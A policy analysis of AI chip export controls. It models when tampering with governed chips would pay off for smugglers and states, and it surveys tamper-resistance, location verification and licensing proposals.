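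N can also exceed one buyer's order, because a workshop that develops a method could sell it or use it for many customers, spreading the cost over all their chips. A designer who considers only the largest single customer would therefore underestimate N. However, a method that produced tens of thousands of working chips would add to supply and push down S.

If buyers would pay 20 percent less for a tampered chip than for a smuggled one because it might stop working, r should include that discount. The most a buyer could spend on tampering would then be $7,200 instead of $18,000 in July 2025, $31,250 instead of $56,250 in April 2026, and $150,000 instead of $225,000 in December.

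### One-off costs and costs per chip

A designer can raise the cost of tampering by making a method expensive to find or expensive to repeat on each chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a chip that halts once it has used up the computation allowed by its current license. Petrie gives priority to stopping attacks that could be applied cheaply to thousands of chips. He is less worried about physical attacks, because they may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on that scale.

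In terms of the inequality, a cheaply repeated method has an m near zero and a q near one, so F is the only obstacle. A physical method may cost less to develop but has a higher m and a lower q. Two invented methods show how the premium affects the choice between them:

- The repeatable method costs $50 million to develop and nothing per chip, and it never ruins a chip.
- The chip-by-chip method costs $2 million to develop and $20,000 per attempt, and it ruins three chips in ten.

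| Prices used | Break-even chips, repeatable method | Break-even chips, chip-by-chip method |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2,800 | Never |
| April 2026 | 890 | Never |
| September 2026 contract | 500 | 47 |
| December 2026, high American price | 220 | 16 |

At April 2026 prices, the chip-by-chip method would cost about $126,800 per working chip, slightly more than a smuggled one. By December, the same method would save money for a buyer of two servers. A high premium therefore weakens the protection that comes from attacks being slow and wasteful, which is the kind of protection Petrie expects current hardware to provide against physical tampering.

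*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts attackers into three tiers by their resources instead of calling a chip "tamper-proof" or not. The lowest tier consists of companies trying to avoid licensing costs or reporting requirements. According to the paper, these companies would probably rely mostly on flaws in software and license checks, and existing security techniques could in principle stop them. But the premium can move a company between tiers, because a company with no reason to pay for laboratory work at a premium of $18,000 per chip might pay for it at $225,000.

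Software updates can reduce N. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module that would stop a chip from running unless its firmware was up to date. If the manufacturer found and fixed the flaw that a tampering method relied on, the method would no longer work on updated chips. An attacker who expected a fix within a few months would have to recover F from the chips available before then. An update might not help if the flaw were in the hardware.

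### How many chips an attacker can afford to ruin

Suppose tampering costs nothing at all, so that m, F and r are zero, but it ruins some chips. The attacker is then in the same position as a smuggler who loses servers to seizure, and tampering stops paying once the share of chips ruined reaches

1 − L ÷ S.

At July 2025 prices, a buyer could ruin 33 percent of governed chips before the working ones cost as much as smuggled chips. A buyer who got three governed chips for $36,000 each and ruined one would have paid $108,000 for two working chips, the price of two smuggled ones. In April 2026 the threshold was 45 percent. In December it was between 60 percent, if a server costs $1.2 million in the United States, and 82 percent, if it costs $550,000. Converting the Chinese price at a more accurate exchange rate would raise the December figures by one or two percentage points.

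The real thresholds are probably a little higher, because L includes a share of the server's other equipment, which may survive when a chip is ruined. If the buyer recovered $10,000 for each ruined chip, the April threshold would rise from 45 to 49 percent.

A designer can influence q directly by making the chip destroy itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes enclosing the accelerator so that a break-in permanently disables it before the attacker can get around the rules. At April 2026 prices, disabling the chip in half of all attempts would have made tampering unprofitable, even for an attacker with free labor and equipment. At December prices, it would have had to work in at least 60 percent of attempts.

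The size of the enclosure also affects the attacker's costs. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures holding anything from one chip to a whole rack. Larger ones are probably quicker to design, but an attacker who opens one reaches every GPU inside. If opening an enclosure cost $80,000, m would be $80,000 per GPU with one GPU inside and $10,000 per GPU with eight. A failed attempt would ruin all eight, so the attacker would risk more each time, but the average loss per GPU would be the same if the success rate didn't change.

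*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each accelerator. An attacker would have to defeat all of them without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 blocks would take up little space, since each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. If the risk of damage at each block is independent, q falls rapidly as blocks are added. With 10,000 blocks and a one-in-10,000 chance of ruining the chip at each, about 37 percent of chips would survive.

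Even if tampering were free, an attacker at July 2025 prices would have needed a failure rate below about one in 25,000 per block to break even. In December 2026, using the high American price, one in 11,000 would have been enough. The calculation depends heavily on the blocks failing independently. If one method defeated all of them, 10,000 blocks would protect the chip little better than one.

Self-destruction also puts lawful owners at risk. Rajaraman and colleagues compared their temporary leases with a rule that permanently locks a chip after one failed location check. In a replay of their simulated 5G measurements, the permanent lock would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. With leases, no honest chip stopped for more than one round. But leases also mean that a failed location check does an attacker very little harm, so any chip losses from tampering would have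 to be caused by the tamper-resistant package, whose cost the paper doesn't estimate.

A protective system that wrongly destroyed one untampered chip in a hundred would cost lawful buyers an average of about $690 per chip at an L of $68,750. A government worried about a $56,000 premium might accept that, but a company running 10,000 chips would lose about $6.9 million of hardware to false alarms.

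### Chips lawfully held abroad

A buyer can spend the whole premium on tampering only if it doesn't also have to pay for diversion. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia lawfully owns governed chips that don't work for customers its license excludes. The chips are already where the company wants them, so it could in principle spend up to S − L tampering with each one, if those customers would pay as much as buyers in China do for smuggled hardware.

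The budget is probably much smaller in practice, because the company could buy ungoverned B300s that operators in the region have been reselling since the November rule. Someone who can get an ungoverned chip outside China for about L has no financial reason to pay L for a governed one and then spend more on tampering. Renting ungoverned chips to Chinese customers may break American law, but renting tampered ones would too.

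A company that keeps its chips at a known address also faces a much larger r, because inspectors can visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors visit data centers at short notice and check a random sample of chips for tampering. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate the odds for a similar check at the factory. If a batch contains 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors test one in every 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one.

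The more chips an operator alters to recover the development cost, the more likely inspectors are to notice. If inspectors test a share s of the chips and always recognize tampering, their chance of finding at least one of n altered chips is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Testing 1 percent of the chips at a data center would give them a 36 percent chance of catching an operator who had altered 45 chips, an 84 percent chance with 180, and a 99.6 percent chance with 560. Those chip counts are the break-even quantities for a $10 million method at the prices of December 2026, April 2026 and July 2025, respectively.

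Suppose an operator caught tampering loses all its altered chips and pays a fine of twice their legal price, the same multiple that BIS charged Applied Materials. With 180 altered chips at April prices, its expected loss would be about $172,000 per chip, three times the premium. Even in December, with 45 altered chips, the expected loss would be about $164,000 per chip, nearly three-quarters of the premium, before any development cost.

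Whistleblowers add to the risk, so Petrie and Aarne expect companies to attempt tampering only with a small number of trusted employees. But they point out that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's scheme to cheat emissions tests, so some companies will accept a large risk of exposure.

### Chips that need diversion as well

For most of the buyers behind the reported prices, a governed chip would also have to cross a border. Let D be the cost per chip of diversion, including whatever the people who arrange it charge. If the buyer pays D for every chip, including those that tampering later ruins, the budget becomes

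m < q × (S − r − F ÷ N) − L − D.

If smugglers compete until they earn just enough to cover their costs and risks, S equals L + D, and the premium covers only diversion. Even with no chip losses, development cost or penalty, m would have to be below zero for tampering to save the buyer money, so the buyer would be better off with an ungoverned smuggled chip.

In July 2025 sellers could make more than $100,000 on each B200 server, according to Tom's Hardware, or at least $12,500 per GPU. If they would not have accepted less, at most $5,500 of the $18,000 premium per GPU was left for tampering and for freight and other diversion costs. The late-2025 premium of about $8,750 per GPU suggests that diversion cost even less by then.

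Prosecutions have probably raised D since then, perhaps to about the $35,800 per GPU that the Taiwanese group earned on the servers it delivered. The table shows how much of the premium remains for tampering at an illustrative D of $8,750 or $35,000, assuming F and r are zero and no chips are lost.

| Prices used | Premium | Left if D is $8,750 | Left if D is $35,000 | Left if D is the whole premium |
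|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $18,000 | $9,250 | Nothing | Nothing |
| April 2026 | $56,250 | $47,500 | $21,250 | Nothing |
| September 2026 contract | $101,250 | $92,500 | $66,250 | Nothing |
| December 2026, high American price | $225,000 | $216,250 | $190,000 | Nothing |

Diversion also lowers the share of chips that an attacker can afford to ruin, because the attacker now loses L + D on each ruined chip. At April prices, that share falls from 45 percent to 38 percent if D is $8,750 and to 17 percent if D is $35,000.

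The last column applies to buyers who pay the going rate for diversion. The other columns apply to someone who controls the servers and could give up some profit to pay for tampering. A smuggler who kept most of the roughly $87,000 per GPU left over in the September contract could afford an expensive tampering method.

A smuggler would have little reason to divert a governed chip while ungoverned chips remain available abroad at a similar price. Diverting an ungoverned chip costs L + D, and diverting a governed one costs the same plus the expenses of tampering. Tampering becomes attractive only when smugglers can get governed chips but not enough ungoverned ones, so even a large scarcity profit doesn't show that anyone would pay for tampering today.

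### Published standards and cost estimates

Published work on governed chips mostly describes the security needed in words instead of dollars. Petrie and Aarne come closest to a cost standard, considering the system secure enough if "the cost of circumvention outweighs the benefits for most actors in most circumstances." For a chip that needs no diversion, the benefit is at most the premium. By that standard, the cost per working chip, including its share of development, would have had to exceed about $56,000 in April 2026 and $225,000 in December 2026.

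A tampering budget based on the premium may fit most buyers, but it leaves out those with the most at stake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, calls for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. The resale price of a B300 is a poor guide to whether a state would tamper.

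Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state openly breaking an agreement might assign thousands of technical experts to the task. At an illustrative $200,000 a year each, 2,000 experts would cost $400 million a year. If they succeeded after one year, the project would break even at about 22,000 chips at July 2025 prices, 7,100 at April 2026 prices and 1,800 at December prices. A state that wanted 10,000 chips would therefore have lost money on the project at July 2025 prices but profited at April 2026 prices.

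CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A data center that allows occasional inspections may need only chips that visibly show when someone has tampered with them, while chips in an openly hostile country need protection that works without inspections. In the inequality, inspections let r replace some of the m and F that would otherwise be needed. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to 4 years, and warned that commercial security features are not typically designed to stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

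*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that shut down if they detect tampering, with the more modest goal of reducing the number of working smuggled chips rather than completely replacing export controls. It expects unauthorized use to become "increasingly difficult and costly over time" as more secure chips replace older ones. A tampering cost below the premium could still meet that goal by making some purchases unprofitable.

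Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. They use hardware that protects cryptographic keys as a reference. As of April 2025, only four devices, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the highest rating under the relevant American standard, FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. This suggests that F is substantial for such devices, but a successful attacker might not announce it. It is also unclear whether the same protection would work around a GPU that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

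*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise found little evidence of how well tamper-proofing works in practice. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a study of smart cards, concludes that attacks on hardware tend to be expensive because they usually need more knowledge and equipment than attacks on software. Whether an attack is worth the expense depends on the reward, which could differ enormously between a smart card and a B300, so costs that deter attacks on cards may not deter attacks on accelerators.

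*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that without a major effort, rule-enforcing mechanisms on AI chips will probably have unfixable design flaws that let attackers bypass them. If so, F could be far lower than $10 million, and even a buyer of one server might break even. Replacing the chips would cost the defenders much more. The paper calculates a cost of $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

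Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that lawful data centers would tolerate protection that raises their total cost by 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent to satisfy regulations and 20 percent with strong political support. For a design in which rival countries each supply overlapping protections, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the overhead could rise from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost without making the design unworkable.

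At an L of $68,750, spending 5 to 10 percent of L on protection comes to about $3,400 to $6,900 per chip. To deter a buyer facing April's premium with no diversion costs, each dollar spent on protection would have to impose roughly $8 to $16 of tampering cost per working chip. At December's premium and an L of $150,000, the range is $15 to $30. Security can achieve high ratios, because a protection may be cheap to manufacture but expensive to defeat. However, nobody has demonstrated such a protection for an AI accelerator.

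CNAS recommends a prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips, and this kind of public test could provide better evidence. If nobody claimed the prize, that would suggest that the people who might win it expect to fail or to spend more than it is worth. But at December's premium, a method that unlocked 1,000 chips without diversion could be worth up to $225 million, so a prize of a few million dollars would mainly attract people who had no intention of selling the method to smugglers.

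## How rules enforced inside the chip would change the premium

The tampering budgets in the previous section depend on buyers being able to get ungoverned chips, as they can today because nearly all accelerators on sale are ungoverned. If Washington required rule-enforcing functions in every new chip, the stock of ungoverned chips would stop growing, and smugglers' prices would change. Today's premium is therefore a poor security target for chips sold under such a rule.

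### Prices once ungoverned chips run short

The five buyers in the earlier example valued a working GPU at $400,000, $250,000, $180,000, $120,000 and $80,000. Suppose the legal price is $70,000 and smugglers can deliver any number of ungoverned GPUs at a diversion cost of $15,000 each. Competition holds the gray-market price at $85,000, so four of the five buy and the premium is $15,000. A designer who relied on that premium might think a $20,000 tampering cost enough to make a governed chip safe, since a diverted and altered chip would cost $105,000 and nobody would choose it over an ungoverned one at $85,000.

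Suppose manufacturers make only governed chips and one ungoverned GPU is left for sale. If tampering were impossible, its owner could charge $400,000, the highest V of any buyer. With tampering available at $20,000, nobody would pay more than $105,000, so the price rises by only $20,000. The same four buyers get working chips as before, even though tampering costs more than the old premium.

The next table shows the market after the last ungoverned chip is gone.

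| Tampering cost per working GPU | Price of a working GPU | Premium | Number of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $105,000 | $35,000 | 4 |
| $50,000 | $135,000 | $65,000 | 3 |
| $100,000 | $185,000 | $115,000 | 2 |
| $200,000 | $285,000 | $215,000 | 1 |
| Over $315,000 | No sales | – | 0 |

In each row with sales, the premium is the cost of tampering plus $15,000 for diversion. To shut out a particular buyer, tampering has to cost more than V − L − D, which doesn't include today's gray-market price S.

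The table also assumes that many workshops can tamper at the same cost. A single workshop with a secret method would charge more. If each working chip cost it $105,000, it would earn most by selling one chip for $400,000 to the buyer willing to pay the most, a profit of $295,000. Selling two at $250,000 each would earn $290,000. The premium would then be $330,000 although tampering cost only $20,000, so a high premium on governed chips would not prove that their protection was strong. A sharp fall in the premium would be more informative, since it would suggest that either a cheap method had spread or demand had weakened.

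### The reserve of old chips

Chips without built-in rules would not run out quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Nvidia's share is over 60 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip Production*, or about 9 million H100 equivalents. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by CSET, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each counted as one H100, smugglers moved about 2.5 percent of Nvidia's share per year.

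Lawful owners outside China might also sell their ungoverned chips for a high enough price and buy governed replacements, which would do the same work for them. Prices in China would approach V only when such owners became scarce or their chips became outdated.

Age would probably matter sooner. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued and every new chip were governed, ungoverned chips would make up about 30 percent of capacity after one year, 9 percent after two and 3 percent after three. The next generation would have no ungoverned version, so buyers who need the newest hardware would pay the new prices from the start.

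Old hardware gains value when new hardware is scarce. A100 servers tripled in price in China between late 2025 and mid-2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan. The A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992 points, about an eleventh of the B300's 56,000. Assuming eight GPUs per server, A100 buyers paid about 5 yuan per point in late 2025 and up to 15 in mid-2026, while B300 buyers paid about 9 and then 18. The A100's price per point rose from 56 percent of the B300's to 84 percent.

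This evidence is only indirect, because the shortage did not involve governed chips. The 600,000 yuan is also the top of the traders' range. The A100 uses far more electricity for the same work, which limits how closely its price can follow a newer chip's.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a milder rule than the one in the example. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, and senators put a companion version in their annual defense bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. On December 4, Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the final defense bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

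The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. If the department accepted attestations alone, the chip would contain no tracker to tamper with.

The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). If the rule applied only to new chips and capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of the ungoverned capacity at the deadline would have come onto the market during that year. Buyers who expected prices to rise would have good reason to stock up.

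The Argentine news site Infobae points out that the Act would reveal where a chip was but would not switch it off. A B300 diverted to Shenzhen would keep working, so its final owner would gain almost nothing by tampering with it. The smuggler, who wants to stay hidden, would have more to gain.

That gain may be small. On the assumptions used earlier for the Taiwanese case, a one-in-four risk of prison cost $26,000 per server, or $3,250 per GPU. If location reports doubled the risk, defeating them would be worth another $3,250, less than a tenth of the $35,800 the group allegedly made on each GPU it delivered. A company hoping to order a second batch of the same size would have much more to protect, because missing chips could end its supply and cost it another $35,800 per GPU. Many smugglers don't plan that far ahead. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told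 Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country, and such shell companies disappear afterwards.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced its own requirement that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence for Commerce Department audits. The software verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check sites after delivery and that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Megaspeed, a suspect customer, bought $4.8 billion of chips in two years. At an assumed $40,000 per GPU, that is about 120,000 chips, roughly as many as the software reportedly covers.

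Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or punish customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its strongest sanction is presumably to stop selling to them. That would hurt a cloud company waiting for the next generation of chips, but not a shell company that never meant to order again. As with the Chip Security Act, defeating the tool would only hide a diversion, because the chips work without it.

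### Licenses that stop the chip

Tampering would be worth far more if diverted chips stopped working without it. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. The bill would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting, Infobae reports.

Petrie's 2024 design for offline licensing would make a chip halt once it has used up its licensed computation. Petrie proposed adding this through a firmware update, which some existing chips might support within about a year. The update would reach only chips whose owners installed it, so chips already diverted would stay unrestricted.

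The length of the license limits what a diverted chip is worth without tampering. With a three-month license, a buyer could run the chip until the license expired. At the American rental rate of $7.19 an hour from early December, three months of continuous use is worth about $15,700, far less than the chip's legal price, L, of $68,750. Chinese rents may be higher, but they would have to be more than four times as high to cover L. Diversion without tampering would therefore rarely be profitable, and the buyer's tampering budget would be as large as the previous section calculated, or up to V − L − D once ungoverned chips ran short.

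Licensing could also reduce demand for tampering. If regulators trusted the mechanism enough to license some chips for customers in China, those customers could buy working chips lawfully. Their V for a smuggled chip would then fall by an amount that depends on the license terms.

### What location checks would cost

In September 2026 CSET published a comparison of ways to check where chips are, covering physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and methods that locate the chip electronically. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory software did not meet the security criterion, so a customer-run tool like Fleet Intelligence might not qualify if the Commerce Department adopted CSET's criteria.

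Ping-based checks use the same timing principle as *5G CATS*, with servers at known places instead of 5G base stations. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. If a ping from a server in Kuala Lumpur makes the round trip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out China. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did physical inspections detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET still recommends a small number of inspections alongside the pings. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.

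Estimates of the total cost are low but vary. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to Transformer, IAPS has also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or about $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers might cost less. CBO expects the Act to cost the Commerce Department $12 million over 2026–2031, mostly for ten extra employees.

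Together, the new servers and staff would cost about $5 million to $15 million a year. If smugglers still moved 225,000 chips a year, the average rate for 2024 and 2025, that would be $22 to $66 per smuggled chip. Checks that raised smugglers' costs by even $100 per chip would cost smugglers more than they cost the government. Tavenner's interview describes the deterrent effect as "unknowable". The estimate leaves out the burden on lawful owners.

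### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated timing-based checks on H100s. These demonstrations make it hard to argue that tracking is outright infeasible, though they don't settle whether the method works across millions of chips.

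Another objection is that a chip's location reveals too little about who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location ping can't distinguish the two. The November 2026 remote-access rule addresses this by requiring exporters to ask who uses the data center.

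Nvidia has also worried that foreign customers would distrust chips with tracking features, especially after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its processors. The company replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors. Some critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that it forbids backdoors of that kind. If customers distrusted governed chips anyway, they would pay more for ungoverned ones in every country. Smugglers would then pay more for their stock, and the premium over the governed chip's price would partly reflect that distrust.

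### How much tamper resistance is enough

People who study these mechanisms disagree about how strong the protection has to be. One view is that tampering needs only to cost more than the other ways of getting a working chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues along these lines that even an imperfect check would help, because it would give investigators an early warning and raise smugglers' risk of getting caught. This standard suits export controls, which already tolerate some smuggling. But a modest tampering cost that sends buyers elsewhere while ungoverned chips are plentiful may deter almost nobody once those chips run short, as in the five-buyer example.

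The other view, from the workshop that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues described, is that protection should withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. A state can value chips far above the market price and spread the cost of developing a tampering method over many chips. Suppose a ministry wanted 10,000 working chips and would pay up to $500,000 for each, with L at $70,000 and diversion costing $15,000 per chip. It would gain as long as tampering cost less than $4.15 billion in total. It could also pass the method on to companies that would never have developed it themselves.

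Every year spent waiting for an accelerator that can resist an attacker with that budget adds to the stock of ungoverned chips. But a weak mechanism can fail all at once if the method for defeating it is easy to copy, whereas smugglers have to move diverted chips shipment by shipment.

The disagreement depends partly on what the rule is for. An export control that stops half of the smuggled chips is still useful. An agreement that limits how large a model a country may train could fail because of one hidden cluster, so it needs protection that a determined state can't defeat. That stricter standard matters less for a location check, because a state that already has the chips can use them whether or not Washington knows where they are. It matters most for operating licenses, because tampering with those would restore the chip's full value.
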